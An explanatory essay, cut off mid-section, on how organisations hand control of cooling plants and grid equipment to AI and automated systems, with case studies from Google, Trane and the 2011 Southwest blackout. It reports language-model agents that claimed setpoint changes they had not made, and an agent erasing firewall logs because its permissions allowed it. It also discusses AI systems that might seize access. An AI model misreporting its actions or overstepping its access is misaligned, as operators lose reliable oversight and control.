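# Deployment decisions that give AI systems control of physical infrastructure

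## What it means to give a machine control

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and chillers. Much of this equipment has run automatically for decades on rules that engineers wrote by hand. More recently, organisations have begun to let systems that learn from data change how the equipment runs. Some now let AI agents do this, using software tools to carry out a task through a series of their own actions. Similar changes have occurred in cloud computing, where software allocates servers, and in financial markets, where it places orders.

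In each case an organisation made a delegation decision, allowing the software to change equipment, capacity or orders without a person approving each action. These decisions vary enormously in what they hand over, and the differences are easiest to see in a small example, such as a single cooling pump.

### From sensor to pump

Suppose a pump pushes chilled water through a coil, and a fan blows air across the coil into a room full of servers. A sensor measures the temperature of that air. A controller, typically a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with a target value, called a setpoint. It then calculates a pump speed and sends it to an actuator, the device that acts on the equipment, here the pump's motor drive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same chain of sensor, controller and actuator in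 its 2023 guide to operational technology security.

In the simplest version the controller follows a proportional rule:

speed = base speed + gain × (measured temperature − setpoint)

If the setpoint is 24 °C, the base pump speed is 60 percent and the gain is 10 percentage points per degree, a reading of 24.6 °C gives a speed of 66 percent. More chilled water passes through the coil, the air cools, the next reading is lower and the pump slows again. This is a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the input. NIST contrasts it with an open loop, in which established settings control the output, and with manual mode, in which people do everything.

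Real controllers use more elaborate rules, but even this simple one has several places where other software could intervene. If the software changes only the setpoint, the PLC still makes the fast adjustments and applies whatever protections engineers have programmed into it. Software that sets the pump speed itself takes over the PLC's job. Software that can rewrite the PLC's program can also remove the protections.

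Control loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. NIST gives cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes. A learned system that picks a new temperature setpoint every five minutes functions as another outer loop above the pump's existing controls.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers often sort a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It runs from Level 0, the physical devices, to Level 5, the corporate network. The AI uses in the table come from guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies issued in 2025.

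| Level | What sits there | For the cooling pump | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, motor drive | Readings from here train models that run higher up |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that computes pump speed | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software, operators' screens | The screen where an operator enters a setpoint | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
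| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Years of stored pump readings | Models predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Energy bills, maintenance budgets | Language models and AI agents improve workflows and analyse plant data |

Most of these uses end in an alert or a recommendation. The models that act on equipment are small and mainly at Level 1. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, appear only at the top, where they typically process plant data rather than control equipment.

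That placement no longer holds everywhere. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. This is supervisory work, at Level 2 or 3 of the Purdue model.

The levels matter for delegation because networks can enforce them. NIST advises firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 and 0. A stricter option is a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but blocks incoming commands. An AI system on the business side of such a gateway can monitor the pump, but it can't control it until somebody builds a path for its commands. That gives whoever controls the network a chance to refuse.

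### Three arrangements on one pump

In advisory mode, the system recommends an action and a person carries it out. A model on a Level 3 server might find that the room could run a degree warmer at night and display a suggested setpoint of 25 °C, which the operator can enter or ignore. The model has no write access, meaning it can read data but can't change settings, so a bad suggestion has no effect unless a person acts on it.

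In closed-loop control, the operator no longer types in the setpoint. The same model reads the sensors every five minutes and writes a new setpoint itself, without anyone approving each change. Operating limits replace the operator's judgement. They restrict what the system may change and by how much, and something outside the AI system enforces them. For example, the PLC might accept only setpoints between 22 and 26 °C and reject any jump of more than half a degree. There should also be a fallback, the manual or conventional control that takes over when the model fails or someone switches it off. For the pump, the PLC could go back to holding 24 °C.

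Giving an AI agent a person's write access is a much looser arrangement. Suppose a facilities engineer asks an agent to cut the cooling plant's electricity use and lets it work through her account. The account can change the pump's setpoint, but it can probably also change alarm thresholds, the minimum water flow, the PLC's program and the settings of every other pump in the building. She has this access because her job occasionally requires it and her employer trusts her to know when to use it. The agent gets the same permissions but may not have anything like her judgment about when not to use them.

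The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives an office example of the problem. A hypothetical company gives a software-patching agent broad write access to its file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they warn that organisations often grant privileges too broadly.

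An organisation can also restrict how an agent acts until the arrangement comes close to closed-loop control, as Joo and Kim did. Their agents could change the plant only through one piece of software, which ran the same checks on every command: whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed something, and whether the change stayed within caps on step size, hourly change and cumulative change. If a command passed, the software wrote the value, read it back and logged it; if a command was refused, the software logged the refusal.

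Over 14 live runs the agents had to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target band, and they succeeded in 12. The checking software rejected 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow the agents to change, nine exceeded the cap on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change, so the rejections partly reflect trial and error. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own operating knowledge recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature, so an engineer might have tried the same thing. The software still rejected them, because a limit outside the agent is meant to hold even when the forbidden command is sensible.

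The agents controlled the pump more reliably than they reported on it. In at least four of the runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with confirmation readings. Operators therefore need the log from the checking software to find out what such an agent did to the pump.

### The arithmetic of approval

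Requiring a person to approve every action, which might seem safer, can take up most of a reviewer's time. For the pump, a model that proposes a change every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, to look at the trend and check that nobody is working on the equipment, the reviews take 14.4 hours a day, or 60 percent of every shift. Adding a second pump on the same schedule raises the load to 120 percent, which is more than one reviewer per shift can handle.

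Control-room practice suggests that the assumed three minutes per review may be too low. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' professional body, gives about ten minutes as the time an operator needs to evaluate an alarm, act on it, and see the process recover. Its target is about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console, and it classes about two as sub-optimal. Unlike an alarm, an approval request doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong, but a model that asks every five minutes would bring a console to the sub-optimal rate even with no alarms. At ten minutes each, a day's 288 reviews would take 48 hours.

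Reviewers can go faster. At twenty seconds each, a day's proposals take 1.6 hours to review, which is feasible, but it is unclear how much a person catches in twenty seconds. The best numbers on this come from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made automated checks the default on most of its plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts they see.

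That figure is weak evidence by itself because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that relayed Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated classifier stopped 937. The human rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Yet users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so people seem to read the plan but then approve the individual steps without checking them.

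The percentages can't safely be applied to a control room, because Anthropic had a product change to justify and programmers differ from trained operators who are responsible for a physical plant. The direction of the result is still what we would expect from the arithmetic.

In some control loops, people have never been able to approve each action. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which makes automatic controllers necessary, but it also regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. The usual way to have both is for a person to set limits on the controller's actions instead of approving each one.

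*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes three roles for humans. A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches and can override the system. A human in command sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds in advance. The paper recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-consequence steps, such as restoring service after a failure. Human approval is more practical for these steps because they are rare.

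When a system acts frequently, people tend to set limits once in advance instead of approving each action. For the pump, the most important human judgement may come months before the model's first command, when someone sets the limits at 22 and 26 °C. Prior review, in which someone with the power to refuse examines the system before it goes live, has to cover that choice. People can still watch the pump and switch the model off afterwards, but by then the model will already have been acting.

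### Why access matters, and what to ask about it

Catastrophic risk from AI is one reason to study ordinary deployment decisions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced AI could cause widespread disruption as societies embed these systems in essential services. The damage a misbehaving system can do depends on both its abilities and its access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a system cannot exercise a capability if it lacks access to the means. They describe two ways a system could gain a dangerous degree of access. People may grant it, out of mistaken assumptions or competitive pressure, or a very capable system may acquire it for itself. Limits on granted access are a weaker defence against a system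 that can seize control, but organisations hand over a great deal of access for ordinary commercial reasons.

An AI system can also cause the harm without having aims of its own. Stix and colleagues list malfunction, alongside misaligned goals, as something that could trigger a loss of control. The 26 °C ceiling on the pump would constrain a system with a wrong sign in a formula as well as a scheming model, provided that neither could change the ceiling.

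Six questions bring out what a delegation decision amounted to:

- What could the system change?
- Within what limits, and what enforced them?
- Who decided that it might?
- Who reviewed the decision beforehand, and could they have refused?
- Who could stop the system, and what took over when they did?
- What did the organisation record?

These questions have short answers for the pump but may not in a large organisation, where the vendor may have chosen the limits, a manager may have approved the project, and the operator who can switch the system off may have had no part in either decision. The answers also show the chokepoints, which are steps that a delegation decision must pass through and where a reviewer can refuse or limit it. One possible chokepoint is the opening of a command path through the plant's firewall.

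The six questions apply whether or not a system learned its behaviour from data, so the comparison includes grid protection schemes and trading programs that follow fixed rules. The decisions to delegate control to these older systems are also better documented than those behind most newer AI systems. The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners focuses on learned systems but allows operators to apply it to logic-based automation too. Engineers can work out much of what a fixed rule will do by reading it, which is far harder with a learned model, so a review that was adequate for a rule-based system may not be thorough enough for a learned system that replaces it. The older cases are therefore a better guide to who had the authority to decide, and to what happened when the limits were wrong, than to how much review a learned system needs.

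## Cooling in Google's data centres

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre removes with equipment such as pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Google began applying machine learning to this equipment in about 2014, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined about two years later. In 2016 the two teams had a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. By August 2018 its successor was changing the settings itself.

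### From recommendations to direct control

The 2016 system learned from records that Google already held, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training a group of neural networks on these records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the team used those predictions to check that a recommended action wouldn't take the plant outside its operating constraints. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by another Google team (Lazic, Lu and colleagues), reports that DeepMind's work improved PUE by changing the setpoints for the temperature of the water leaving the cooling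 tower and for the injection of chilled water.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives operators' feedback as the reason for moving the system from advisory mode to direct control. The operators vetted the system's recommendations and learned some practices from them, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

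The operators whose approval had been the safeguard wanted to stop giving it. Their complaint is easy to believe, since approvals add up quickly when a system proposes changes every few minutes. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the operators had rejected a recommendation, or why, which would have been the best available evidence on whether the vetting was still useful. If operators had caught even a few dangerous recommendations, the new system's limits would have needed to block them too.

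Google announced direct control on 17 August 2018, but its graph of the results starts in September 2017, so the system had probably been running for most of a year before the announcement.

### The control cycle and its safeguards

Every five minutes, software in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations that break its safety constraints, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

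Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which screen actions in advance. The system estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and eliminates those with low confidence. It also checks actions first against a list of constraints that the data-centre operators wrote and then against those of the local control system.

Continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety constraints, and the cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. If the AI violates a constraint, control passes automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a "neutral state". The handover is gradual to avoid abrupt changes to the equipment. The conventional rules that ran the plant before remain available as the fallback. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

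These safeguards differ in how much they depend on the model being right. The AI system produces its own confidence estimates, so they give little protection when it is confidently wrong. The local check is stronger because it can block an instruction whatever the model predicted, but its value depends on how tight the local constraints are, and Google hasn't published them. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

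### What the savings figures measure

Google reported large savings from both systems, but it measured them in different ways.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 40% less energy for cooling | About 12% better at launch, about 30% better nine months later |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per unit of cooling delivered |
| Baseline | The same site with the recommendations off | Historical performance before AI control |
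| Coverage | One live data centre | Not stated, though the system ran in several data centres |
| Who made the changes | Operators | The AI system |

The 40 percent cut in cooling energy amounts to a much smaller cut in a data centre's total energy use. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, which is all the energy used for anything other than computing. A site with a PUE of 1.12 spends 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units of computing. A 15 percent cut would reduce the overhead to 10.2 units and the total from 112 to 110.2, a saving of 1.6 percent. That is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale. Evans and Gao illustrate the result with a single "typical day" of testing, on which energy use dropped when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. They don't say how long the whole test lasted.

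The 2018 figure uses kilowatts per ton, where a ton is a rate of cooling equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A plant that draws 600 kilowatts to deliver 1,000 tons runs at 0.6 kilowatts per ton, and a 30 percent improvement lowers that to 0.42. If the plant still delivers 1,000 tons, its energy use falls by 30 percent. If it delivers 1,200 tons, it draws 504 kilowatts, a saving of 16 percent. The measure therefore can't rule out that Google's plants were delivering more cooling than they needed to, though nothing suggests they were.

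The baseline is also unclear, because "before AI control" could mean before any machine learning or could include the period when operators followed the 2016 system's recommendations. In the second case, the 30 percent would come on top of some of the earlier savings. The figures therefore can't show whether Google gained or lost efficiency when it stopped having operators carry out the system's recommendations.

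Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12 to 30 percent to the growing supply of training data. They may be right, but weather and software changes could also have contributed, and the graph doesn't separate these effects. It plots a trailing twelve-month figure over less than a year of direct control, so the early points must either include data from before the launch or cover less than twelve months.

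### A trial in two commercial buildings

Much better evidence comes from a later trial outside Google's own buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related system with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. The two test sites were a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

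Reinforcement learning is a method in which software improves its choices by acting and receiving a numerical reward, here for using less energy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed example without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than a predictive model. However, Luo and colleagues, who mostly worked at DeepMind and Google, call their core algorithm "similar" to the data-centre one. How the software picks an action matters more to a reviewer than whether it is called reinforcement learning, and the paper by Luo and colleagues is unusually open about how their software does this.

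Every five minutes the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that the rules allowed. Ten neural networks then predicted what each would do over the next 15 minutes. For a sensor with an upper limit, a combination survived only if

average predicted peak + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the networks predict an average peak of 44.6 °F with a spread of 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the software discards the combination. With a spread of 0.3 it would survive. The software usually chose the survivor with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 percent of the time, though, it deliberately favoured promising actions that the networks disagreed about, in order to learn from the result. The owner of a building would presumably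 want to know about these experiments before approving the system.

The ten networks could easily agree and still be wrong if they shared the same flaw. The old controller had held many settings constant, so its records barely showed the effect of changing them. Early models predicted those records well without using the actions at all. The team caught the problem by testing the models against a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew to be true, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The developers carried out this form of prior review themselves.

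#### Design and savings

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned system and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They excluded data from the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned system used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building.

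This design is far stronger than a comparison with past performance. The baseline was also demanding, because the team had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial. But both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues think the variety of weather during the tests makes the result more likely to hold across the year. I expect smaller savings in a hot summer, because equipment running near capacity leaves the software few options.

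#### Limits and the off switch

The developers worked with Trane and the facility managers to draw up 59 constraints on the system's actions and 24 on sensor readings. At one site it could set each chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52 °F, and chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours. The software could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but could only predict whether sensor readings would. The managers tolerated small violations of the sensor limits, which occurred about as often as under the old controller.

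The constraints were difficult to write down. Facility managers could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action. In other cases the old controller was taking actions that the rules prohibited the learned system from taking. The developers and Trane then relaxed the rules. That was reasonable, but it means that the limits somebody approves before launch may have changed a month later.

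A limit also depends on the accuracy of the sensor used to enforce it. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so the software learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to deliver water at the permitted maximum of 45 °F. This correction was sensible, but if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have pushed the water above the real limit while every reading looked fine.

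The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned system took over only when an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the learned system broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either the developers or Trane could also turn the learned system off by hand, but only Trane could turn it back on.

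### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

Other companies have since given learned systems direct control of data-centre cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which a model sets how much air the supply fans deliver. During the pilot, fan energy fell by 20 percent on average and water use by 4 percent. The model controls only the airflow setpoint; the permitted temperature and humidity ranges stay fixed. Meta trained the model in a physics-based simulator because one that learned on the working plant might overheat the servers. This was more cautious than the Trane trial, which used live experiments. In 2024 Meta was extending the approach to its existing data centres.

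*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that controlled the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator, which was outside the development team, at first let the system control only 4 of the 11 units in a room. Once those runs had gone well, the operator allowed 6 and then all of them.

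Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent and no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. The highest savings came from comparing runs in October and November with a few hours of conventional control in May, so the change of season may account for part of the difference. The savings are also small relative to the servers' energy use. In one room, the cooling units' energy use fell from about 6 percent of the servers' to just under 5 percent, excluding the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water.

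Google has tried learned control on its server floors as well. Lazic and colleagues let software vary fan speeds and valve openings at random for three hours, within a safe range and with a cap on each change. They then used a simple model of the results to run the floor. They estimated that the method could save about 9 percent of server-floor cooling costs, but they compared only about a day of its operation with a week of conventional control.

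Commercial suppliers are now selling AI control more widely. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of the DeepMind announcements, went on to run Phaidra, whose software directly controls customers' industrial plants, as he explains in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. In August 2026 Phaidra announced a partnership with InfraPartners to build AI-based cooling controls into prefabricated data centres, according to Phaidra's *News & announcements*. Factory installation could change who decides to give the AI control, since a buyer might receive a building where the AI is already set up to send commands to the cooling equipment.

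Other projects are at an earlier stage. NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026 of AI that adjusts cooling equipment, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Researchers at Penn State trained an agent in a virtual data centre and estimate that it could cut cooling energy use by 25 percent (Tkacik, 2026, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*).

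Buyers should be careful with all these percentages. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what an operator can achieve at its own site. Google's 40 percent saving from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark, even though it came from a system that only gave advice.

Google's current reliance on direct AI control is hard to establish. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. One of the company's senior engineers discusses using AI to optimise cooling plants in the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, so the work evidently continued in some form. Google does not appear to have published how many sites run under direct AI control, or whether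 it widened the operating range as it said it would.

### Who decided, and who reviewed the decision

No public record appears to name the person or committee that approved direct control at Google. The 2018 announcement credits the operators with the idea. The version on Google's blog, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (2018), adds Amanda Gasparik of Google to the DeepMind authors, Gamble and Gao. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) reports that Joe Kava, then Google's vice president of data centres, promoted the project's potential savings in the press, but this doesn't establish that he approved direct control.

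There is also no public record of anyone outside the company reviewing the system before it went live. Google may well have reviewed it carefully in private, but outsiders had little to examine, and Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) remarked that much of the data remained unpublished.

Google could proceed this way because it owned the plant, employed the operators and had the developers in-house, so no customer or supplier had to agree before the software could act. The people best placed to block the deployment were probably inside the company. Operators wrote one set of constraints, and somebody had to configure the local control system to accept commands from the cloud. Either could presumably have objected, but Google has not said whether anyone did.

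In the two later trials, the developers needed another organisation's consent, so the published accounts are clearer about who could refuse. Trane controlled the switch for the AI system in the commercial buildings, and the data-centre operator in China decided how many cooling units to hand over. Neither trial had a fully independent reviewer. Trane's employees co-wrote the paper on the commercial buildings. Global Data Solutions, which supported the Chinese experiments, helped fund that research, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

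## Automatic protection schemes on the North American grid

On the North American power grid, a remedial action scheme automatically disconnects generators, cuts off customers or reconfigures lines when it detects a condition that engineers chose in advance. No operator approves the action. The scheme's owner must get approval from a separate organisation before putting it into service, whereas Google could let software run its cooling plants without asking anyone outside the company.

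That requirement comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the standard, PRC-012-2. *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by Henneberg and Erwin, puts the number of schemes at 552, using counts from 2013 and 2016, with just over half in the West. Their logic is fixed and often simple enough that a few wired relay contacts may be sufficient, though owners also use programmable logic controllers and personal computers.

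### A scheme for two lines

One of NERC's examples is a power plant that supplies a city over two parallel lines, neither of which can carry the plant's full output alone. Suppose the plant has four 200 MW units and each line can carry 500 MW. With both lines in service, each carries 400 MW. If lightning knocks one out, all 800 MW shifts to the other, loading it to 160 percent of its limit. That line's protection may soon disconnect it too, and the city would lose the whole supply.

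A remedial action scheme could apply this rule:

if the combined flow was above 500 MW and either line opens, trip two units

The surviving line then carries 400 MW. The 500 MW threshold, called the arming level, keeps the scheme idle whenever one line could carry all the power alone. Relays can act in a fraction of a second, so nobody has time to approve or cancel the trip. Operators can take the scheme out of service beforehand, and some schemes act only if an operator has armed them.

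### Approval before operation

The owner must submit drawings of the scheme and describe the conditions that trigger it, the actions it takes, its detection logic and settings, and how the owner will test it. The owner must also supply studies showing that the actions solve the problem, and an evaluation showing that the scheme won't interact badly with other schemes and controls.

This package goes to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area and can order other operators to act. The coordinator has four full calendar months to respond in writing, unless it and the owner agree on another schedule, and it can ask for any further information. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies before switching the scheme on. If they disagree about the remedy, the coordinator makes the final decision. Other organisations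 may join the review but have no authority to decide.

NERC chose the coordinators because they can see across neighbouring systems and are less likely to have a stake in a particular scheme. Earlier versions of the standard assigned the review to regional bodies. According to Henneberg and Erwin, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards for the United States, objected that those versions barely defined the review and that the regional bodies also audited compliance. FERC treated those versions as unenforceable. It approved PRC-012-2 in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), and the standard took effect in January 2021. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the Texas reliability body, lists no replacement among the standards due to take effect.

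#### When one component fails

The review includes two tests of what happens if a single component fails. The first test covers a component that fails when the scheme is supposed to act. Suppose the relay that should trip one of the two units is broken. Only one unit trips, which leaves 600 MW on a line that can carry 500 MW, so the scheme has failed. The owner could install a second relay or have the scheme trip three units instead of two. If one of the three units then failed to trip, the other two would still bring the line down to 400 MW.

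The second test is whether the grid can withstand the scheme acting when it shouldn't. If a faulty sensor wrongly reported an open line, the three-unit version would disconnect 600 MW unnecessarily. The grid must then remain stable, without cascading outages, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. Tripping an extra unit therefore helps with the first test but makes the second harder to pass. Owners can reduce false trips by requiring two out of three sensors to agree.

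Schemes that the coordinator designates as "limited impact" are exempt from both tests. A scheme qualifies only if it cannot cause or contribute to a cascade or similar grid-wide failure, either by acting wrongly or by failing to act.

#### Checks after approval

At least every five years, a planning coordinator must check that the scheme still works on the current grid and doesn't conflict with other schemes. Each time the scheme operates or fails to operate, its owner has 120 days to analyse whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had unintended effects. If any of these checks reveals a deficiency, the owner must produce a plan to correct it within six months. The owner must also run a functional test every six years, or every twelve for a limited-impact scheme.

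These intervals are long. Coyne gives 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first five-year evaluation of schemes that existed when the standard took effect, and 1 January 2027 for the first six-year tests. The standard also doesn't require coordinators to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily find out how often they refuse a scheme or demand changes.

### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

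In 2011, a technician in Arizona was isolating equipment on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power west towards San Diego. He lost his place in the procedure, skipped a step and opened a switch that was still under load. An electric arc formed, and the protection system correctly disconnected the line within 43 milliseconds. The inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) found that the grid should have withstood the loss of the line, because operators must run the grid so that losing any single line causes no wider failure. The same line had tripped two months earlier without a cascade.

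This time, most of the power shifted to Path 44, a group of five lines running south to San Diego from the San Onofre nuclear plant. Some went through the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District and overloaded two transformers there. The district had set the transformers' relays to trip at 127 percent of normal rating, so the transformers disconnected within 40 seconds, before operators could reduce the load.

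An automatic scheme at San Onofre was set to cut Path 44 if the total current on the path stayed above 8,000 amps. The current climbed towards that figure for ten minutes.

| Time | Event | Approximate Path 44 current afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two Imperial transformers trip | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer trips, followed by 444 MW of customer demand | 7,200 amps, after a peak of 7,800 |
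| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | Another Imperial line trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme trips the S Line | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts Path 44 | None |

San Diego, the Yuma area of Arizona and part of Baja California were now an electrical island with far more demand than generation. As frequency fell, another layer of automatic protection began disconnecting customers to restore the balance, but generators were also being disconnected to prevent damage to them. In Baja California, automatic controls shed 512 MW of demand while about 590 MW of generation tripped. The island's frequency briefly levelled off at about 57.2 hertz, but three of San Diego's generators had protection set to trip them at 57.3. The whole island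 was without power 17 seconds after the San Onofre scheme acted.

About 2.7 million customers lost power, some for up to 12 hours. A customer here means an electricity meter, so the number of people affected was higher.

#### How the S Line scheme made things worse

The S Line connected the Imperial district to San Diego's network. The line's remedial action scheme protected a transformer in the district. It tripped generators at La Rosita in Mexico when the northward flow into Imperial exceeded 269 MW, and tripped the line itself when the flow exceeded 289 MW.

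San Diego was relying on the La Rosita generators. When the scheme tripped 432 MW of generation there, the city drew more power from the north and the current on Path 44 rose by about 1,100 amps. The transformer the scheme protected was loaded to only 38 percent of its normal rating, and its own overload protection would not have acted below 178 percent.

In simulations by FERC and NERC, Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps if the scheme had tripped only the S Line and left the generators running. The San Onofre scheme might then not have acted, and San Diego would probably have kept its power, though the Imperial district would still have collapsed. If the S Line scheme had done nothing, Path 44 would have stayed above 8,000 amps and San Diego would have lost power anyway. Tripping the S Line would therefore have helped San Diego if the scheme hadn't tripped the generators first,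 so it is too simple to say that the scheme caused the blackout.

#### Why operators did not intervene

No organisation was monitoring the 8,000-amp trigger. California's grid operator was watching a lower limit on Path 44 and believed it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below that limit. It called up extra generators, but none could start in time.

San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers by hand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The inquiry equates 8,000 amps with 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is roughly 620 amps. Disconnecting those customers would have lowered the final current from 8,700 amps to about 8,080, which was still slightly too high. The utility might have disconnected more with ten minutes' warning, but only if somebody had known what the automatic scheme was about to do.

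#### Schemes that nobody had studied together

The San Onofre scheme had never operated before. Its owner, Southern California Edison, had classed it as a "safety net" for extreme events and believed this exempted it from study. The company also hadn't checked how the scheme would interact with the nuclear plant's own controls, and both reactors shut down seconds after it acted. In the inquiry's simulation, San Diego and Baja California would have kept their power if the scheme had not operated.

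The S Line scheme also went without periodic assessment because the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional reliability body, classed it as a local scheme. The Imperial district chose the settings without studying how they fitted with its other protection, and San Diego's utility put them into effect after checking only its own systems. By 2011 the original reasons for the scheme may no longer have applied, because the district had added another transformer and San Diego's utility had changed its network.

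WECC widened its definition of a remedial action scheme to include both classes on 1 October 2011, about three weeks after the blackout. The inquiry later made 27 recommendations, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, including periodic review of all such schemes.

#### Whether today's review would catch them

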